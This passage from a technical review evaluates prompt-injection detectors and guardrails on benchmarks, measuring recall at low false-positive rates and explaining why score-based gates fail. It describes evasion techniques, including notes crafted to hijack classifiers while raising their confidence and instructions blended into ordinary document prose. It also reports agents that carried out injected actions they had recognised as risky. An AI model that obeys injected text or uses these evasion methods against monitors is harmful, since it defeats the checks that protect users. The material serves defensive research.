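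The same page shows how sharply recall can drop at this end of the curve. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its table, had an AUC of 0.943 but a recall of zero at 1% FPR. Its precision at 80% recall was 0.982, which works out to about seven false alarms, or an FPR of roughly 1.5%. Allowing two or three more false alarms therefore raises recall from zero to 80%. The model probably gave its top confidence score to several harmless records, so no threshold could separate them from the attacks with the same score.

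Liu's two judges had a task closer to the guardrail's, since they also received the user's request. At 1% FPR they caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in agent tool outputs. They are far smaller than GPT-5, so the difference between their results and OpenAI's could come from the models, the data or the question asked.

Prompt Guard 1 allows a more direct comparison between its maker's figure and an independent one. According to Jacob and colleagues, Meta reported that the detector caught 71% of attacks at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. When Jacob and colleagues tested it in early 2025, it caught only 12.8% at about that FPR, and 22.8% at an FPR of 2.9%.

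Part of that gap could come from how Jacob and colleagues read the detector's output. Prompt Guard 1 gives separate probabilities for "injection" and "jailbreak", and they used the jailbreak probability after the detector's developers told them it was closer to their definition of an injection. Liu added the two probabilities and still measured a recall of only 2.9% to 36.0% at 1% FPR on three other tests. None of these independent tests came near Meta's figure, though it may be correct for Meta's data.

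### Carrying a threshold to other harmless text

A developer usually sets a threshold on one collection of harmless text and relies on it for another. Jacob and colleagues tested a fairly mild case of this with two versions of their detector, one trained with chat messages and one without. For each version, they set four thresholds on text from applications, which combines an instruction with data, and applied them to ordinary chat messages.

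| FPR on application text | FPR on chat, with chat in training | FPR on chat, without chat in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.61% | 2.15% |
| 0.5% | 1.03% | 1.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.38% |
| 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.32% |

When the training data contained no chat, the strictest threshold produced more than six times the intended rate of false alarms. Adding chat nearly eliminated that excess, but it lowered the detector's recall on application text from 70.9% to 53.7%. A provider that screens every kind of traffic would probably accept the lower recall, but a developer whose detector never processes chat messages has no reason to.

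The error can be much larger when the new text is unlike anything in the detector's training data. Fomin (2026) measured this in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using probes that read the internal activity of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The roughly 105,000 texts came from 18 public datasets and included jailbreaks and harmful requests, so the task was broader than detecting injections.

In an ordinary test, the training and test texts come from the same datasets. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains the probe on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUC was 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. With three other language models, the AUC was above 0.99 in the ordinary test and between 8.0 and 16.5 points lower in the leave-one-dataset-out test.

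The effect on false alarms is easiest to see in the emails from Enron, all of which are harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 0.8% of 4,000 Enron emails when other Enron emails had been part of its training. When it had seen none, it flagged 17.4% of 10,000. The same threshold gave these rates on the five harmless datasets, each of them new to the probe that screened it:

| Harmless dataset | Texts | FPR |
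|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca | 9,997 | 2.0% |
| SoftAge | 1,001 | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts | 9,924 | 7.6% |
| Enron emails | 10,000 | 17.4% |

The overall FPR was 6.8%, which doesn't represent any of the five well. The Enron emails produced more than 60% of the false alarms, so a test with fewer emails would have produced a much lower rate for the same kind of probe.

Fomin suspects that detectors partly learn to recognise datasets. Several of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe can classify an Enron email correctly just by recognising its style. A separate classifier identified a text's source from the model's activity 89.1% of the time. Dataset recognition can't explain all of the loss, because the loss was also large on datasets that contain both attacks and harmless text. Removing the 14 most suspicious features from one version of the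 probe made no difference, so Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts are the cause. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points.

A language-model judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold, but the wording of its question affects recall and FPR much as a threshold does. Fomin tested four wordings on Llama 3.1 with 10,054 indirect injections and harmless prompts. Recall ranged from 11%, at an FPR of 1.4%, to 93%, at an FPR of 18.9%. The wording with the highest recall, which told the model to act as a security analyst, flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA. A question that works well on one kind of text therefore needs to be checked on others, as a threshold does.

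### Detectors on agent tool outputs

Agents mostly read text such as database records, lists and short confirmations, which looks nothing like an email or a chat message. Liu tested fifteen detectors on outputs of this kind from two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and a messaging service, and τ-bench imitates customer service for a shop and an airline.

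At their default thresholds, some detectors flagged far more tool outputs than ordinary texts, and others far fewer.

| Detector | FPR on 7,504 READMEs, emails and web pages | FPR on 339 AgentDojo outputs | FPR on 1,533 τ-bench outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
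| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% |

Someone choosing between ProtectAI v2 and Qualifire Sentinel based on the first column would pick the wrong one for an agent. The detectors' rankings are more similar between the two environments. Liu compared these rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the FPRs in the two environments was 0.67, so roughly five out of six pairs of detectors came in the same order in both. The rates themselves can still differ a great deal between environments, as Prismor's do.

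Formatting accounts for some of the false alarms. AgentDojo's outputs label each value with a key. On a test set of harmless and injected outputs, removing the keys lowered PIGuard's FPR from 20.0% to 6.7% and barely changed its recall. Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source, and labelling the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its FPR from 85.6% to 4.4%. These changes take little effort and improve a gate that stays at its default threshold. They help much less at the strict end of the curve, where PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the AgentDojo injections at 1% FPR with the keys removed.

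To measure recall, Liu set each detector's threshold separately on every test so that exactly 1% of that test's harmless texts raised an alarm. The table therefore leaves out the error from using a threshold on texts it wasn't set on, and a detector would probably do worse in an application. AgentDojo supplied 432 injected outputs, τ-bench 584 and BIPIA 2,435. For the τ-bench attacks, Liu took strings from a fourth benchmark, InjecAgent, and put them in product names, where an outside seller might write them.

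| Detector | Recall on AgentDojo | Recall on τ-bench | Recall on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

Detector rankings barely carry over from one benchmark to another. The correlation is 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent environments, and with only fifteen detectors, either figure could be due to chance. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of the AgentDojo injections but 1.2% of the attacks in the mixture that Lan and colleagues assembled. At the default threshold, its FPR was 10.0% in their test and no more than 0.6% in any column of Liu's results.

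PIGuard's training data, which include 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, help explain its extreme results. Liu tested it only on BIPIA attacks that aren't in that data, but these come from the same makers and appear in the same kinds of document. The training data also include 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts outside any tool output. Training on these attacks did not help PIGuard in the τ-bench test, where the surrounding text was unfamiliar. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other attacks.

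Horizon-Labs' results also suggest that what a detector learns depends heavily on the form of its training texts. The detector did best in both agent environments after training on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, even though Liu found none of the three benchmarks' attacks in the parts of its training data most likely to contain them. The evidence is still thin, because only two of the fifteen detectors have enough published information to check their training data this way, the comparison of seen and unseen attacks includes just nine unseen ones, and a search for exact copies can't find paraphrases.

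All of these tests use fixed attacks. Attackers who adapt to a detector lower its recall further, so a curve measured on fixed attacks overstates the detector's recall against them.

The FPR is easier to measure than recall because it requires no attacks. A developer can replay an agent's routine tasks, score the outputs and set the threshold that blocks an acceptable number of tasks. Recall at that threshold remains uncertain until someone plants attacks in the same kinds of output. A published recall from another benchmark is a poor substitute. PIGuard's recall, for example, was 95.1% on BIPIA but 2.1% on AgentDojo.

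## Why can a gate built on one signal not be tuned out of its errors?

A gate that uses only a score treats any two texts with the same score alike. If a harmless email and an injection both score 0.7, every threshold either blocks both or passes both. Changing the threshold changes which errors the gate makes, but the minimum number of errors depends on how much the scores of attacks and harmless texts overlap.

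### The limit on recall

Total variation distance measures how much the score distributions of attacks and harmless texts differ. It is the largest difference, over all sets of scores, between the share of attacks and the share of harmless texts whose scores fall in the set. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the two groups have no scores in common.

The scores that trigger an alarm are one such set. Recall is the share of attacks in it, and the FPR is the share of harmless texts in it. The gap between them therefore can't exceed the distance:

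recall ≤ FPR + total variation distance.

If the distance is 0.5, a gate with a false-positive rate of 1% can catch at most 51% of attacks. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on monitors for failing agents, applies this bound to any detector whose alarm depends only on what it observes, including detectors that use more complicated rules than a threshold.

Here is an invented detector that gives only three scores.

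| Score | Share of attacks | Share of harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 2% |
| Medium | 40% | 18% |
| Low | 30% | 80% |

Blocking high and medium scores gives a recall of 70% and an FPR of 20%. This gap of 50 points is the largest that any rule gives, so the distance is 0.5. Blocking only high scores gives a recall of 30% and an FPR of 2%. To reach an FPR of 1%, the gate would have to block a random half of the high-scoring texts. It would then catch 15% of attacks, far below the 51% that the bound allows.

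The bound is loose here because the distance is the greatest height of the best ROC curve above the diagonal, which usually occurs at a much higher FPR than is acceptable for a gate. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) gives an extreme example from privacy research. With a distance of 0.1 and an FPR of 0.1%, the bound allowed a recall of 10.1%, but the best possible test reached only about 0.2%.

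The GPT-5.5 judge that Lan and colleagues tested shows the same thing for injections. It caught 82.9% of attacks at an FPR of 13.0%, so the distance between its two groups of scores was at least 0.70 on that data. The upper limit on its recall at an FPR of 1% was therefore at least 71%, but its actual recall was 8.4%. So a large distance doesn't prove that a gate is good, although a small one does prove that it is poor.

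A detector under a tight limit can still have a respectable AUC. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the highest AUC that a distance of TV permits as

1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For a distance of 0.5, that is 0.875.

The limit is stricter for a gate that must keep its FPR low for every user as well as on average. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) shows this for software that detects AI-written essays. If one student's style is at a distance of 0.05 from the AI's, and the university allows an FPR of at most 1% for each student, the software can catch no more than 6% of AI-written essays. Similarly, if a provider used a single gate and promised every customer an FPR below 1%, the customer whose ordinary text looks most like an attack, perhaps a security company, would limit the share of attacks the gate could catch for all customers.

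Moving the threshold only trades false alarms against missed attacks along a fixed curve. Retraining can move the curve, because the new score may pick up differences in the text that the old one missed. But no score computed from the text alone can distinguish an attack from a harmless input with the same wording. To do that, the gate needs other information, such as the user's request or who sent the text. Each of the signals below leaves out information that would distinguish some attacks from harmless texts.

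### Trigger words

Many injections contain words such as "ignore", but so do many harmless texts. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to see how detectors handle the harmless ones. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary prompts, and a language model and three people with security expertise removed the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around the remaining trigger words, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The test has 339 prompts, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three.

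The table shows how often each detector flagged these prompts and ordinary harmless text. The last column shows each detector's average recall on two sets of attacks, BIPIA and PINT (a benchmark from the security company Lakera).

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Ordinary harmless text flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
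| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

The three detectors that caught more than 90% of attacks also flagged nearly every harmless prompt in NotInject. Prompt Guard 1 flagged a slightly larger share of these prompts than of the attacks. Llama Guard 3 almost never flagged them, but it also missed most attacks. More trigger words usually meant more false alarms. ProtectAI v2 flagged 23.9% of the prompts with one trigger word, 52.2% of those with two and 54.0% of those with three. When Li and Liu gave ProtectAI v2 the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?", it put most of its attention on "ignore" and classified the question as an injection.

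Newer safety classifiers do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for its own model, LLaDA-Guard, and at most 3.5% for Qwen3Guard in any of the three groups. Granite's rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. But NotInject contains no attacks, so a low false-alarm rate on it doesn't show that a classifier can detect injections, as Llama Guard 3 illustrates.

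A high false-alarm rate on NotInject doesn't prove that the trigger words cause the false alarms, because something else about the prompts could set off a detector. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* by deleting the trigger words from the 113 prompts that had three of them.

| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
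|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words explain more than half of ProtectAI v2's false alarms and most of Prompt Guard 2's. They explain hardly any of Deepset's, which seems to flag most prompts with or without them. The paper's headline figure, a rise in false refusals of up to 50 points from trigger words, comes from comparing different prompts. Lakera Guard flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts with trigger words, but deleting the words from the latter lowered its rate by only 11 points. Lakera Guard is a commercial service and may also have changed over time, since it flagged only 20.4% of the trigger-word prompts in the 2024 test.

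Models can also learn to use position in the prompt as a shortcut. Li and colleagues showed this with language models trained to resist injections, which are not detectors but learn from similar examples. They gave a Mistral model prompts that each contained two harmless exam questions. After training with a method called SecAlign, the model failed to give a usable answer to 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second, up from 2.3% of the second before that training. Injected instructions usually come late in the training examples, so the model had probably learned to treat late text as an injection.

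Li and Liu tried to train the trigger-word shortcut out of their own detector, InjecGuard. They fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so each alarm exposed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences containing the tokens that raised alarms, and retrained the detector from scratch with those sentences added to its training data.

| Added sentences | NotInject prompts flagged | Ordinary harmless text flagged | Attacks caught |
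|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 14.0% | 71.1% |

The first 500 sentences improved all three figures, so retraining improved the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. After that, false alarms kept falling but recall fell too, much as they would with a higher threshold. A standard technique for removing shortcuts also lowered both, bringing the false-alarm rate on NotInject down to 13.3% and recall down to 65.5%.

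The improvement on NotInject probably overstates the benefit of retraining, because the same language model, given the same prompt, wrote both the added sentences and the test. On a set of difficult harmless texts from PINT, retraining lowered the false-positive rate only from 12.1% to 8.9%. The examples that Shire and Kim added to their training data had the same weakness.

### The same sentence in a different context

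Some sentences are harmless in one place and an attack in another. "Delete all previous output" belongs in the manual for a disk utility, but it is probably an injection if it turns up in an article retrieved for a news summary. A detector that reads only the sentence must give both cases the same score. On such pairs the distance is zero, so recall can't exceed the FPR.

Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, tested a detector for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model. The detector, nokast-secureRAG, is a language model with about half a billion parameters that reads the user's question along with the retrieved text. A larger model wrote 5,233 pairs of questions and retrieved texts to train and test it, and a second large model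 checked the labels. The main test used 659 pairs on which the two models agreed, including 311 attacks and 342 harmless pairs.

| Detector | Reads | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| nokast-secureRAG | Question and text | 99.4% | 2.6% |
| nokast-secureRAG, question removed | Text | 98.7% | 3.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | Text | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M (Prompt Guard 1) | Text | 90.0% | 69.0% |
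| Pattern rules | Text | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | Text | 43.7% | 45.9% |

Not seeing the question can't be the main reason for Prompt-Guard-86M's false alarms, though Rai attributes them to this because harmless how-to text is full of commands. ProtectAI v2 didn't see the question either, and it caught nearly as many attacks with about a tenth of the false alarms. The number of false alarms may also depend on how a tester counts Prompt-Guard-86M's two alarm categories.

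The first two rows give the fairest measure of what the question adds, because they use the same model. Adding the question cut false alarms from about 13 to about 9 of the 342 harmless pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. The model does use the question, since giving it one from an unrelated pair raised the FPR to 8.5%. But it was trained with questions, and a model trained on the texts alone might have done better than the result in the second row.

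The user's question should matter most where the text is ambiguous. To test such cases, Rai used 120 matched pairs in which the same sentence appears once as legitimate documentation and once as an injection. A pair counted only if the detector labelled both versions correctly. The full nokast-secureRAG did so for 75.0% of the pairs, ProtectAI v2 for 54.2%, the pattern rules for 17.5% and Prompt-Guard-86M for 9.2%. ProtectAI v2 could get some pairs right without the question because it saw the whole retrieved text, and the text around the sentence differs between versions. The results therefore reflect the surrounding text as well as the user's question, and the detectors also differ in their training.

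The labels of these pairs are less certain than those in the main test. In about half of the pairs, the model used to check the labels gave a different label to at least one of the two texts. All of the data are synthetic, and nokast-secureRAG was trained on texts from the same generator, which gives it an advantage over the other detectors in both tests.

### Signals from inside the model

A detector that reads a model's internal activity can use more than the text's wording, but it still has to measure a particular signal. Whether the model has detected an injection is a different signal from whether it is following one. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five internal measures on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it.

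- **PIShield** is a simple classifier trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. It reads the activity at the last token of the prompt.
- **J-Lens** translates internal activity into words that the model could be about to use. Here, a classifier looked for concepts related to attacks.
- **Attention Tracker** measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction.
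- **Role Confusion**, in the version adapted for this test, measures how much the outside text resembles a system message inside the model.
- **The exposure probe**, based on work by Dong and colleagues, is trained to detect that an agent has just read an injection.

Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format. A language model judged twice, separately, whether each response had carried out the injected instruction, and unclear cases were reviewed further. Attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma. The table gives each measure's AUC for telling successful or failed attacks from the harmless inputs.

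| Measure | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, and the other three were better at detecting attacks that worked. On Gemma, J-Lens was close to chance on the attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognise a blatant injection and therefore refuse it, whereas a subtler one may influence the answer without leaving a strong trace of recognition.

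The pattern appeared for every measure on both models, but its cause is less clear. Like PIShield, the exposure probe is trained to detect whether an injection is present, yet it falls in the other group. Successful and failed attacks also differ in wording and length. On Gemma, the researchers had strengthened 234 of the 569 successful attacks with a fixed recipe, so a measure could be responding to the recipe. Only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen were strengthened this way, which makes the Qwen results easier to trust.

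Other work supports the distinction between an injection's presence and its success. Gupta and Tembey cite BASIS, a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues, in which a probe for the presence of an injection separated attacks from clean inputs perfectly (AUC 1.000). The same score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUC of only 0.707, while a probe trained directly on success reached 0.953. Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps at which an agent had read an injection and their probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of them, the agent explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that did nothing to protect against it.

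The choice of detector for a gate depends on which misses matter most. An attack that the model would have ignored does little harm if it gets through, so a developer worried about harmful actions might prefer Attention Tracker. A security team that wants to know who is attacking it would prefer PIShield. Adjusting one detector's threshold can't make it rank texts as the other does. Lowering PIShield's threshold catches more successful attacks but also flags more harmless texts, which on Qwen often score higher than those attacks. The test results don't include recall at a low false-positive rate, so Attention Tracker's AUC of 0.949 doesn't show that it would make a usable gate.

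### The model's own confidence

When a language model classifies a text, the probability it assigns to its chosen category can also serve as a signal. An injection that changes the answer may lower this probability, called the model's confidence. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that raises an alarm when confidence is low. The models sorted news articles into four topics, and the attacker added a note to make them choose the wrong one. The researchers call a successful attempt a hijack.

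In one example, the model classified a sports article as sports with a probability of 1.00. With the note added, it classified the article as world news with a probability of 0.80. That drop ranks the hijack as more suspicious than nearly all clean articles, but it doesn't trigger the gate. The researchers set the threshold on 100 clean articles so that at most 5% would raise an alarm. This put the threshold at a confidence of 0.62 to 0.70, among the few articles that were hard to classify, so an answer at 0.80 passed.

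The researchers then tested 200 other articles with two notes. The first only asserted the wrong topic, and the second was also meant to raise the model's confidence. The results below are for the three models they accessed through a provider's API.

| Model | Articles hijacked by first note | Hijacks missed | Articles hijacked by second note | Hijacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 60% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
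| Kimi-K3 | 27% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

About 4% of clean articles raised an alarm, close to the target. Hijacks still tended to have lower confidence than clean answers, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.91 for the first note and 0.70 to 0.79 for the second. The miss rates for the first note are imprecise, with 95% intervals spanning 21% to 100% across the three models, partly because so few articles determine the threshold. Three similar runs gave miss rates between 42% and 76%.

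Confidence is a weak signal against an attacker because the attacker writes part of the text that determines it. On open-bosun, a smaller model the researchers ran themselves, a search for effective notes produced hijacks with a median confidence of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for clean answers. The gate would therefore have flagged clean articles first, and lowering the threshold would do more harm than good.

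Getting a second answer from the same text didn't help much either, because it added no information that the attacker hadn't influenced. When Yao and colleagues gave the hijacked articles to a second model, it chose the attacker's topic in 99% to 100% of cases. Asking the same model again in different words produced the attacker's topic every time.

### A larger judge with the whole context

A large language model could use more information than these narrow signals by reading the user's request, the retrieved text and the agent's planned action together and judging whether they fit. Its output would still be one score with one threshold, so the bound would still apply, but the extra information could separate attacks from harmless cases much more widely. In principle, a judge that uses this information well can't do worse than one without it.

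The evidence that it works in practice is suggestive. Liu's two judges and OpenAI's guardrail were all given the user's request, and their recall at an FPR of 1% ranged from 54% to 99.8%, but neither test isolates the effect of that context. Rai's test does, but it used a small model and the difference was about four false alarms. None of these tests compared one large judge's recall at a fixed low FPR on the same cases with and without the context.

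A larger model does not remove these errors on its own. In Li and Liu's tests, GPT-4o, reading the text without any context, caught 79.1% of attacks and flagged 13.3% of the NotInject prompts. InjecGuard, a far smaller model, had nearly the same rates and took about 15 milliseconds per text, compared with nearly 8 seconds for GPT-4o.

Extra context can also make a detector worse if the detector can't use it properly. Sheltron's recall at a 1% FPR fell by more than half when Liu added the user's request to its input. Rai cites a 2025 study by She and colleagues in which adding harmless retrieved documents changed Llama Guard's verdict in roughly 8% to 11% of cases. A judge also has to read the attacker's text to assess it. Yao and colleagues suggest that a judge's probability may fail as the classifiers' confidence did, but they didn't test this.

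Some cases remain ambiguous even with the full conversation. Suppose a user tells an assistant to deal with the requests in today's email, and one message asks for an invoice to go to a new address. A colleague and an attacker could write that message in the same words. A judge that sees only the request and the message has to treat them alike, however capable it is. It would need to know who sent the message to tell them apart.

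## Which reworded attacks do detectors still miss?

An attacker can disguise an injection by changing its spelling or encoding, which alters the characters but leaves the words recoverable, or by making the same demand in different words. The attacker can also change the injection's apparent purpose, either by making the demand look like ordinary business, as in the invoice message above, or by replacing it with a false statement that demands nothing.

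| Change | Signals it weakens | Signals it usually leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or encoding | Pattern rules, word-based classifiers | The odd characters themselves, and the meaning once a program has restored the text |
| Wording | Pattern rules, trigger words | The meaning of the demand, and often a break in style |
| Apparent purpose | Trigger words, the meaning of the text read on its own, sometimes style | A mismatch with the user's task, the source of the text, and the model's internal activity if it obeys |

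Disguised characters cause few misses in published tests, though the evidence is thin. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector caught 98.7% of such attacks, but it had been trained on the same disguises. Attackers may also rarely use them. In *BrowseSafe++*, only 17 of 38,675 attacked web pages are classed as encoding attacks. Most of the attacked pages carry injections that a browser agent encountered in everyday use between September 2025 and September 2026.

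How the researchers chose the pages limits what these counts can show. They found candidates with a language-model classifier and 25 pattern rules, then kept a page if at least four of six model verdicts were "injection". An attack that escaped those checks couldn't enter the benchmark. This may be why 37,095 of the injections are explicitly worded, while the researchers class only 1,182 as indirect and 398 as stealthy. Subtle attacks could be far more common on real websites than the benchmark suggests.

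### Ordinary-sounding requests inside a document

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested ProtectAI v2 and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 on instructions added to the end of emails and tables from BIPIA. In 60 cases, the instruction inserted a scam or misinformation. In the other 150, which Biswas calls behaviour hijacks, it changed the form of the model's answer, for example by asking for a translation or encoded text. The attacks themselves are in plain language, so they test how detectors handle wording and purpose, not encoding. Biswas left out BIPIA's other categories, such as requests to recommend a book, because a detector could reasonably treat them as harmless.

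For each detector, Biswas set a threshold that flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts typed directly to a model, then used that threshold throughout.

| Attacks | Number | Missed by ProtectAI v2 | Missed by Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | Missed by Prompt Guard 2, 22 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 396 | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Injections typed directly | 263 | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Harmful content in a document | 60 | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
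| Behaviour hijacks in a document | 150 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

All three detectors did well on jailbreaks but badly on hijacks. A lower threshold wouldn't have fixed ProtectAI v2, which already flagged 39.7% of the 778 harmless documents but only 30.7% of the hijacks. Its AUC on this test was 0.424, worse than chance. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless documents, the three detectors missed 99.3%, 96.0% and 100% of the hijacks.

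The two larger detectors also differed in which attacks they missed. Prompt Guard 2 missed 3 of 30 attacks that inserted misinformation (a 95% interval of 3% to 26% for the miss rate), while ProtectAI v2 missed 24 of the same 30 (63% to 90%). Both missed most requests to translate the answer (25 and 27 of 30, respectively).

To find out why, Biswas scored instructions with harmless and harmful wording, first alone and then inside a document. The table gives the average scores, where 1 means certainty that the text is an attack.

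| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Putting the harmlessly worded instruction in a document cut ProtectAI v2's score from 0.523 to 0.070, even though the document is what makes it an indirect injection. To test whether the extra length caused the drop, Biswas surrounded the same instructions with either coherent harmless text or neutral filler of the same length. With 600 characters added, the average score was 0.007 in coherent text and 0.600 in filler. Length therefore can't explain the drop, and ordinary prose around an instruction seems to hide it from this detector. Some of the difference may arise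 because the filler itself raises the score.

Prompt Guard 2 failed differently, scoring the harmlessly worded instruction near zero whether it appeared alone, in coherent text or in filler. The surrounding text therefore did not cause the miss. The detector scored harmful wording higher, which fits its good result on misinformation.

Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to the presence of an injected instruction. That describes Prompt Guard 2 well, but ProtectAI v2 scored the harmless wording higher than the harmful wording when each stood alone. An average of 0.070 is above ProtectAI v2's threshold of 0.028, so it doesn't mean that every such attack passed. The inputs were short, with a median of 19 tokens, about a sentence. Biswas presents the explanation as exploratory, and it needs testing on longer documents from other sources.

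Missed attacks usually scored far below the threshold. Their average scores were about 0.001 to 0.007, so a rule that sends only uncertain cases to a person would let them through. Biswas measures this with "severity", the average of one minus the score over all missed attacks, which was between 0.99 and 1.00. However, severity had to be above 0.97, because missed attacks score below the threshold and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028.

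Expected calibration error, a standard check on a detector's scores, can overlook these misses. It compares the scores with the actual share of attacks among texts with similar scores, and a value near zero suggests that users can read the scores as probabilities. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, the error was 0.062 on the documents with harmful content but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The overall figure was low because the 778 harmless documents, most with correctly low scores, outweighed the 60 attacks. The rarer attacks are, the less their scores affect the overall figure.

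Pattern rules also miss many attacks worded as ordinary requests. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the rules of prompt-shield, an open-source detector, on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of explicit attempts to override instructions and 99% of attempts to extract data, but only 37% of subtler indirect requests. The test covered only one set of rules, and the 37% averages results that range from 11.7% to 75.4%, so there is too little evidence for Munirathinam's conclusion that this is a structural limit on any detector that screens a model's input. The test also provides little evidence about false alarms, since the reported check for them used only eight clean prompts.

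Attacks from real websites show a similar contrast. The *BrowseSafe++* researchers gave detectors each page as HTML, as Markdown (a plainer text format) and as an accessibility tree, the outline that screen readers use. The whole injection was present in every version. Even so, recall on Markdown was lower by different amounts for different attacks:

| Attack type | Test pages | Fall in recall on Markdown |
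|---|---|---|
| Preference overrides, false claims about available tools, and role manipulation | 501, 1,156 and 2,385 | 13.7 to 15.9 points |
| Explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions | 976 | 4.2 points |

Changing the format thus seems to reduce detection less for blatantly worded attacks than for attacks that could pass for ordinary page content. The paper doesn't name the detector behind these figures or the format it compares with Markdown, so the figures support only a general pattern.

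A detector can also catch an attack in one format of a page and miss it in another. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single format and 87.7% in at least one of the three. Blocking a page whenever any format is flagged would add false alarms. The model flagged 35.0% of harmless accessibility trees, so the combined FPR could hardly be lower than that.

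### Text in the same register as its surroundings

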